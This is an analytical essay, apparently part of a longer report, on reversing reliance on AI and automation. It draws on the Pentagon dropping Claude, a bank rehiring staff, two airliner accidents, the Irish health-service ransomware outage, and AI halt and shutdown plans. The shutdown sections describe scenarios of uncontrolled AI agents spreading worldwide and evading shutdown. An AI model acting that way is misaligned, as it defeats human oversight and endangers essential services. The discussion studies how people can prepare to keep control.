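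Replacing Claude did test human oversight. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that she worried about a slightly higher risk of automation bias at first, because people would look for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. According to Scientific American, the change most exposed heavy users, who had built the most customised workflows and knew Claude's weaknesses well. Michael reported that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better", but that preference doesn't show that they catch its errors.

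A change of supplier can still leave people with more work if the new system lacks features. Another official told Vincent that work he finished in 20 minutes at home with Claude took four hours on government systems. He blamed the department's chatbot platform, which did not let him build agents or connect the AI to his inbox. This is one person's estimate, and it concerns everyday office work rather than targeting.

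The appeals court accepted the department's fear that an AI model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Using several suppliers reduces that risk, but a network failure could cut off all their models at once. The department would then depend on analysts who can work without the models, whom its published plans for replacing Claude barely mention.

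### Staff who had not yet left

Commonwealth Bank of Australia came closer to putting people back to work. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot to answer calls. The bank claimed the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this and said calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones.

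In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts. It acknowledged that it had not properly considered all of its business needs and that the jobs were not redundant. The 45 employees could keep their jobs, move to another role in the bank or leave.

This reversal required very little new skill. Only a few weeks had passed, so the staff were still available, knew the bank's products and had recently answered the same kinds of calls. Klarna had already shrunk its workforce and had to hire again. If Commonwealth Bank had waited two years, most of the 45 would probably have found other work, and the bank would have had to train their replacements.

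The bank reversed its decision about jobs but did not announce that it was withdrawing the bot, so staff and the bot would have shared the calls. If the bot resolved simple questions, such as how to find a balance, a higher share of the calls reaching staff would have been difficult, as after a rollback. Public reports don't show whether this happened or how well the staff coped.

The bank's experience shows that timing can make a reversal easy, even when the employer has planned it badly. A deployer could deliberately make reversal easier by keeping the displaced staff until the AI has been used for a full year, including ordinary and busy periods.

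### Air France 447: hand flying with part of the protection gone

Pilots may have to take work back from automation within seconds. Airliner automation follows fixed rules and, unlike modern AI, does not learn, but investigators can reconstruct in detail what happens when only part of it stops.

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected. The autothrust, which controls engine power, disconnected shortly afterwards.

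The flight control computers also switched to a backup set of rules called alternate law. Under the usual rules, called normal law, the computers stop a pilot from raising the nose so far that the aircraft stalls and the wings lose much of their lift. On this flight, alternate law removed that protection and made the aircraft respond more directly when the pilot rolled it left or right.

The captain was on a rest break, and two co-pilots were at the controls. The one flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet while losing speed. The stall warning sounded continuously for almost a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall, and the co-pilot flying kept making mostly nose-up inputs. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than three minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

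The 2012 final report by the BEA, France's accident investigation agency, found that the co-pilots had not been trained at high altitude in manual handling or the procedure for unreliable airspeed. They did not connect the loss of speed readings with that procedure, which mainly involves holding a known nose angle and power setting. The probes were blocked for only about a minute, so a crew that had held the aircraft steady would soon have had normal readings again.

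Several functions that were still working made the situation harder to understand:

- **Flight director.** These bars on the pilot's display show which way to steer. They disappeared and came back several times, and at times they pointed nose-up. The BEA considered that the pilot might have followed them. The procedure required the crew to switch them off, which they did not do.
- **Automatic trim.** This adjusts the tailplane so that the pilot doesn't have to hold the controls in one position. In response to the pilot's inputs, it moved the tailplane far towards nose-up and left it there.
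- **Stall warning.** The computers treated the readings as invalid when the measured speed was extremely low, which silenced the warning. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back, so the right action seemed to cause the alarm.

The crew therefore needed to fly by hand and know which of the remaining functions to ignore. Other crews had lost their speed readings in similar aircraft and kept control, so the situation was survivable. But those crews did not all face the same sequence of warnings, and the accident alone doesn't show how many trained pilots would have kept control.

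### Asiana 214: an automatic throttle that had stopped controlling speed

The Asiana crew's Boeing 777 had no equipment failures as it approached San Francisco in good weather on 6 July 2013. The airport's glideslope, a radio signal that guides aircraft down to the runway, was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent largely by eye. The pilot flying was an experienced captain with fewer than 50 hours on the 777, and the instructor beside him was on his first trip in that role.

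The aircraft was too high. The pilot chose an autopilot mode that he expected to bring it down, but the altitude set in the system was above the aircraft's current altitude, so the aircraft began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

This combination put the automatic throttle into a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where the pilot set them and does not control speed. The automatic throttle was still switched on, and the pilot believed it would keep the aircraft from getting too slow. The display showed the new mode, but the crew did not notice.

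With the engines at idle, the aircraft sank below the correct path and slowed from its target of 137 knots to 103. The crew noticed the problem at about 200 feet but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when it was too late. The tail hit the seawall in front of the runway, and three of the 307 people on board died.

In its 2014 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the crew's handling of the descent, their poor monitoring of speed and their delay in abandoning the landing. It also found that the throttle and autopilot were complex, and that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had not explained them adequately.

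Asiana encouraged its pilots to use as much automation as possible and did not encourage hand flying on ordinary flights. The NTSB concluded that if the pilot had flown the 777 by hand more often during training, he would probably have noticed the falling speed and added power.

The accident therefore supports Bainbridge's view that monitoring depends on hands-on practice. The pilot had to check one number and push two levers forward, which requires no rare skill. He was late partly because he thought the automation was still doing this.

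### Stepping down through levels of automation

Airlines teach pilots to use less automation when it confuses or overloads them. Warren Vanderburgh, an instructor at American Airlines, popularised the idea in a 1997 lecture. He criticised crews who kept reprogramming the flight computer while the aircraft went the wrong way, and advised them to switch to a simpler level of automation and reprogram the computer later.

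| Level | What the automation does | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed route | Follows a stored route and controls height and speed | Programs the route and monitors |
| Selected values | Holds the heading, height and speed the pilot dials in | Chooses each value and monitors |
| Hand flying with guidance | Shows where to steer; may still control speed | Moves the controls and monitors what remains |
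| Hand flying without guidance | Little beyond the basic flight controls | Sets the nose angle and power from the instruments |

If a controller changes the runway ten miles before landing, the pilots could spend a minute looking down to enter the new approach into the flight computer. Or one of them could immediately set a heading and altitude on the autopilot, keep watching the aircraft, and enter the approach when there is time. If the autopilot turns the wrong way, the pilot can disconnect it and fly by hand.

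This method works only if pilots can manage the level below the one they are leaving. They must also decide to step down while they still have time, and check what each button press has changed. Training therefore has to cover every level and the moves between them.

Regulators strengthened that training after the two accidents and others like them. In January 2013, six months before the Asiana crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more on ordinary flights. Later that year it issued a rule requiring simulator practice in slow flight, unreliable airspeed and recovery from a full stall. The Air France co-pilots had lacked practice in this kind of flying at high altitude. Airlines had until March 2019 to comply with the rule.

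The ladder is a simplification. A working group of regulators, airlines and manufacturers reported in 2013 that several airlines had found the ladder didn't match their aircraft, because pilots can switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight director on or off in many combinations. The Asiana crew had the autopilot off and the automatic throttle on but inactive. A pilot who thought only in terms of levels could easily have misjudged which level the aircraft was on.

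### Whether a mixed state demands more

Pilots monitor the system when flight is fully automated and do the work themselves when it is fully manual. When only some tasks are automated, they do some of the work, monitor the rest and keep track of which tasks the automation is handling. Fully automated and fully manual flight both require less of that last skill. The crews in both accidents lost track of what the automation was doing.

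A mixed state can still be easier overall. Airline pilots make most landings by hand, often with the automatic throttle controlling speed, and nearly all of these landings are safe. In the experiments on partial automation, people made the most tracking errors when they had no automation. Investigators study the rare flights that go wrong, so their reports can't show how often mixed states cause trouble.

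Less automation also probably would not have helped either crew. The Air France co-pilots lacked training in flying by hand at that altitude, and losing every automatic function would have exposed the same weakness. The Asiana pilot might have watched his speed more closely if he had switched the automatic throttle off himself, but he had little practice flying the 777 that way.

On balance, a mixed state requires more kinds of competence than either extreme, but not necessarily a higher level of each. The added difficulty depends largely on whether people know what the automation is doing. With a clear spoken warning that the throttle had stopped controlling speed, the Asiana crew would have needed no more skill than in an ordinary hand-flown landing. The pilot skill experiment by Casner and colleagues and the Polish colonoscopy study also suggest that practising the manual task alone may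 not prepare people for a mixed state.

A hospital could repeat Asiana's mistake if it switched off its haemorrhage tool without telling radiologists that their queue was no longer sorted by urgency. They could read scans well and still leave an urgent one waiting. A notice at the top of the queue would help them more than another month of practice reading scans.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

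An aircraft has a limited number of modes, and its makers can list them, test them and display the current one. Language models have no such list, so analysts who moved from Claude to ChatGPT could not look up which kinds of intelligence report the new model would misread. A supplier's update can also change the model's behaviour again. Oversight may therefore be harder after a partial removal of AI than after a partial failure in a cockpit.

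The Pentagon's staff, however, had months, while the Air France crew had about four minutes between the first sign of trouble and the crash. An organisation that plans a selective removal can choose the date, train people first and tell them exactly what will stop. Many offices can also postpone work, which a crew in flight cannot do.

Pilots are also better prepared than most people who use AI, because they hold licences and their airlines regularly test them in simulators that reproduce rare failures. None of the accounts of the Pentagon's migration mentions a comparable test for analysts. If pilots can still misjudge what their automation is doing, analysts without such tests probably can too, although they will usually have more time to notice a mistake.

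Stepping down also requires a simpler method to fall back on. Airline pilots switch to a simpler mode that is already in the aircraft and that the airline has trained them to use. The Pentagon's analysts sometimes fell back on Excel, but for much of their work they switched to another AI model. To prepare for losing AI altogether, the department could pick a few kinds of report each week and have analysts produce them without it, first with ordinary software and then from the raw documents. Colleagues would check the results against the AI's version.

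## Full withdrawal: shutdown plans and a health service without computers

When the Pentagon gave up Claude, it moved most of the work to other AI models. Full withdrawal would leave no other model to move to. None of the cases described so far comes close to a whole economy giving up AI after relying on it heavily. The evidence on full withdrawal therefore consists of plans for stopping AI and analogies, such as the months in 2021 when Ireland's public health service had to work without its computers.

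### Plans for a general halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, wants governments to be able to stop AI development worldwide. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) defines a "Halt" as a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI (the most capable systems) until experts have good reason to think it is safe to continue. That could take decades. The "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional means to call a Halt on demand. The paper argues that even people who see no need for a Halt should want the Off Switch.

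A Halt would not be a full withdrawal. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) expect many of the benefits of narrow AI systems to remain available. A hospital could probably keep its haemorrhage tool during a Halt, but its staff might lose the general chatbot they use to draft letters.

Barnett and colleagues distinguish between the powers to restrict training, further training of finished models, and inference. Restricting only training would produce a pause. Full withdrawal depends mainly on the power to restrict inference, because governments would need it to take away models that people already use.

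The paper lists 35 measures that governments might need, including tracking shipments of AI chips, inspecting data centres, testing models and keeping model files from leaking. Barnett and colleagues rate 15 of the measures as free of technological hurdles, 12 as needing significant work and eight as having no working prototype. The ratings cover only the technology, so a government could still lack people trained to carry out a measure in the first group.

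Two reports from RAND, a US research organisation, cover AI emergencies. One of them, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers hold regular training exercises and set out how staff should escalate a problem.

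The other report, *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), describes four such exercises. Fifty people, 17 of them current or former US officials, played the president's security advisers for two hours. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted water and power systems. Halfway through, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading worldwide.

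In all four runs, the players doubted that the United States could shut down the affected machines on a wide scale. They wanted to shut down the riskiest ones first, but didn't know which those were or how to coordinate with the companies that owned them. The scenario was invented and the players relied on memory and instinct, so the exercises show what experienced people thought was missing, not how a real shutdown would go.

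### Keeping essential services running

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the usual argument for an off switch assumes that stopping the system creates no greater hazard. That assumption is weaker if AI supports essential services. An extreme example is shutting down the whole internet, which would severely disrupt essential functions and probably still wouldn't stop a rogue AI completely (Vermeer, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, 2025).

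The table shows how much each of the main plans offers on this point.

| Plan | Who has to act | Skills it assumes | Essential services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and colleagues | Governments, preferably together | Tracking chips, inspecting data centres, testing and securing models | Fail-safes for markets, power grids and supply chains |
| Somani and colleagues | Developers and governments | Recognising a loss of control, escalating it, rehearsing the response | Recommendations concentrate on detection, escalation and containment |
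| Smith and colleagues | The president and advisers, with the companies that own the systems | Tracing an attack, knowing what to unplug, coordinating with companies | Backups for finance, food and health care |

Almost all of these skills are for oversight and shutdown. Smith and colleagues come closest to discussing manual skills when they infer that physical systems may need manual backups. But neither they nor Barnett and colleagues estimate how many people it would take to run those backups or how well trained they would need to be.

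One reason may be who took part. Smith and colleagues list the departments of War, State, Treasury and Commerce and the intelligence agencies as sources of players, but not the departments responsible for health, agriculture or energy. A hospital manager, for example, might have asked who would read medical scans.

### The Irish health service in May 2021

Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) provides the country's public health services, with over 130,000 staff and 54 acute hospitals. At about 1 a.m. on 14 May 2021, criminals set off ransomware, software that scrambles an organisation's files so that attackers can demand payment. Hospitals were reporting locked systems before 3 a.m. The HSE then switched off all its IT systems and disconnected the national healthcare network from the internet, according to PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review commissioned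 by the HSE's board.

The shutdown cut off the attackers, but staff lost access to patient records, laboratory systems, payroll, email and networked phones, and many went back to pen and paper. According to The Stack, a technology news site, 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled services, including surgery and radiotherapy.

For *A resilient workforce* (2023), Moore, Khurshid and colleagues held focus groups with 36 staff a few months later. Many of their colleagues had always worked with computers and had never kept records on paper, so more experienced staff had to train them. Radiologists went back to printing images on film, and teams used personal phones, WhatsApp and the post.

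Some problems had little to do with anyone's skill. Backup systems held only the last 7 to 15 days of basic patient data, which soon went out of date. Clinicians treated people without knowing their histories and put off appointments that seemed low-risk. The radiotherapy department couldn't find out which patients to call to tell them not to come in.

Radiotherapy was the hardest service to continue. Radiation treatment stopped, and clinicians had to reconstruct the details of some very high-dose treatments from memory. The health service sent some cancer patients to private hospitals, which *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* describes as of major importance during and after the attack. When the public service returned, staff treated patients at weekends for several weeks to make up for gaps in treatment.

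By contrast, one participant called the effect on services that still used paper records "negligible". In some residential homes, staff had more time to sit and talk to residents. This fits the idea that people who have delegated less have less to relearn. But most of these services dealt with less urgent needs than a hospital, so their reliance on paper may explain only part of the difference.

The focus groups are better evidence of how staff coped than of how well patients did. Participants chose to take part, and Moore and colleagues did not measure errors or harm. Staff described the strain as worse than the cumulative effect of the COVID-19 pandemic, and one clinician reported working days of more than 16 hours. People can work such hours for a few weeks in an emergency, but a permanent withdrawal would need enough staff to work normal hours.

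### Recovery and preparation

Recovery took more than four months. A month after the attack, the HSE had unlocked about 47% of its servers and restored about 51% of its applications. By 21 September it had recovered every server and 1,075 of 1,087 applications.

The HSE was also lucky that on 20 May the attackers released a key that unlocked the files, although the HSE and the government had said they would not pay. PwC concluded that recovery would very probably have taken much longer without the key. The HSE would probably also have lost a significant amount of data, because it copied its backups to offline tape only periodically.

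The HSE shut down its systems within hours, but it had not worked out beforehand what depended on them. PwC found that the HSE had no prepared list of its most important clinical systems, so the recovery teams could not start with those. The Stack reports that the HSE also had almost no documented recovery plans for an attack on this scale. The HSE had to set up a crisis room in another organisation's offices the next day, and a larger situation centre a week later.

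The HSE was even weaker at detecting the attack. The attackers had been inside the network for eight weeks, and the HSE received several warnings that it did not investigate as a security incident. One hospital and the Department of Health acted the day before the ransomware went off and prevented attacks on their own networks.

Staff needed authority as well as skill. Moore and colleagues heard that hierarchies flattened and that people on the wards made decisions and proposed solutions themselves. A week after the attack, doctors, nurses and midwives received clinical indemnity, which covers them against legal claims. A hospital planning to work without AI could decide in advance whether a radiologist working at night may change a procedure and whether she would be liable for doing so.

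### Losing computers and losing AI

In some ways the Irish staff faced a harder problem than people giving up AI would. A hospital that withdraws from AI keeps its patient records, phones, email and scanners. It can also choose the date, whereas the HSE had a few hours in the middle of the night.

In other ways their problem was easier. The computers had mostly stored and moved information, while the doctors still made the diagnoses. When they lost access to patients' histories, they kept the skill of interpreting them. AI that reads scans or drafts treatment plans makes some of the judgments itself, so people who have relied on it for years may have all the information they need but be less able to interpret it.

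Younger staff had never learned to keep paper records, an example of what Tsim and colleagues call never-skilling. Experienced colleagues could teach them on the job because filling in a form is fairly simple. Nobody could teach a new doctor to find a small bleed on a CT scan that quickly.

The Irish staff also knew that the computers would come back. They could postpone low-risk appointments and catch up later, and they could send urgent patients to private hospitals. After a full withdrawal across society, the backlog would keep growing unless people could do all of the work, and private hospitals would have lost their AI too.

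In radiotherapy, extra skill could not have replaced the missing systems for most patients. Likewise, if AI comes to run something that people can't do at all, such as adjusting thousands of devices every second, practice won't prepare them to take over. Before a full withdrawal, somebody would have to identify these functions and then find older software to run them, redesign them or close them.

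### Manual work in every function at once

Full withdrawal requires the most manual competence because every function that used AI needs people who can do the work unaided, all at once. In the hypothetical office described earlier, the number of staff rose from 10 to 50. One office might manage that by hiring or borrowing people from elsewhere, but if every office withdraws in the same month, they will all be competing for the same people.

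Teachers would also be scarce. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a region needs 50 people who can read head scans unaided, and that each competent reader can train two others in six months. The number of readers then triples every six months. A region that starts with five readers would have 15, then 45, then 135, passing 50 after 18 months, while a region that starts with one would take two years. A region with none couldn't begin training until someone had relearned the skill from textbooks and old scans, or from abroad.

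The calculation is too optimistic, because new readers may be poor teachers and experienced ones also have patients to see. But it suggests that keeping a few experts in every function matters more than keeping many in only some. It also suggests withdrawing AI from one function at a time, unless the danger requires withdrawing it from all of them at once, because trainers can then move from one team to the next.

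After a full withdrawal, there would be no new AI output to check, so staff would no longer need to know how a particular model tends to fail. But some oversight would continue for a while. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to, because people and other systems may already have acted on the component's output. Programs written by AI would still be running, and doctors would still be relying on diagnoses AI had helped make. People would have to decide which of these to check again, and programmers might have to repair code that no person had written or fully read.

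Somebody would also have to make sure that AI stayed off, since people quickly looked for ways around Italy's ban on ChatGPT. If only one organisation or country withdrew AI, its people would still receive, and have to judge, letters, software and analyses that others had produced with it.

### Whether people would have the influence to withdraw

Full withdrawal also requires that people can decide on it and enforce the decision. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that they will always be able to. Companies and governments take account of what people want partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders. If AI does more of the work, they have less reason to do so, and people could lose influence without any AI system seizing power.

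As Chin and colleagues summarise the paper, incentives could separately pull the economy, culture and the state away from human preferences, until people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". The paper's proposed remedies include measuring how much influence people have lost, limiting AI's influence and strengthening human influence.

Radiologists who read most scans themselves can refuse to use a faulty tool, and the hospital has to listen because it needs them. If the hospital has only two radiologists left, who mainly approve the tool's reports, their refusal disrupts its work much less. The people best placed to ask for a withdrawal would then have lost their influence at the same time as the skills to carry it out.

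One objection is that influence doesn't depend only on work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet in many democracies they have considerable political power because they vote and own property. A society could likewise protect people's influence through elections, ownership and law, even if AI did most of the work. But courts, police forces and tax offices enforce those protections, and people currently staff them. If AI took over that work too, the protections would depend on whoever controlled the AI.

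Others question the emphasis on control itself. Chin and colleagues cite Lee (2021), who argued that people never had control and so can't lose it, and Nyholm (2022), who argued that control over others isn't always good. Both wrote before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared, so they were answering the wider worry about losing control of AI. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people might keep control of what they care about, such as a reliable food supply, without directly controlling the AI systems involved.

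That definition makes the question more practical, since people can aim to stop using AI but control that outcome only if they could reliably achieve it. It also shows the limits of keeping skills in reserve. A hospital that trains ten radiologists for emergencies and otherwise relies on AI has made withdrawal more feasible, but those radiologists have little bargaining power because the hospital doesn't need them on an ordinary day.

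### Whether smaller reversals depend on full withdrawal

Barnett and colleagues say that the machinery for a global halt would also help governments restrict particular dangerous activities. The players in the RAND exercises asked for targeted shutdowns because they doubted that a general one would work. The smaller options might still seem pointless if full withdrawal is out of reach, because a developer or supplier would know that its customers could never leave, but neither Barnett and colleagues nor Smith and colleagues make this argument.

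The argument has some force in a negotiation, because a customer who can't manage without a supplier has little to threaten it with. But the customer needs only another supplier, or an older model, to leave that supplier. The Pentagon removed Claude without showing that its analysts could work without AI, and Anthropic's customers went back to Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 became unavailable. A partial reversal can therefore succeed even where nobody has shown that full withdrawal is possible.

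The argument is stronger when a single fault affects every alternative. If the older model and the rival models all have the same flaw, a rollback or a change of supplier doesn't help, and the hospital has to read its head scans without AI. Even then, it needs people who can read the scans, not a whole economy that is ready to give up AI.

Manual skill also affects how soon it makes sense to stop. Suppose switching off the haemorrhage tool would harm five patients through delays, and leaving it on would harm 50 if it is faulty. The hospital should switch it off once the chance of a fault exceeds 10%. If practice at working without the tool reduces the harm from delays to one patient, the threshold falls to 2%. Staff who dread working without the tool will probably wait for more proof. The HSE might also have waited if it had had another way to contain the attack.

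How long people would have to manage without AI depends on how long the repair takes. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. If control could be regained, people might need to run essential services without AI only until the systems were safe again. The Irish health service needed more than four months to restore its computers, even with the attackers' decryption key.
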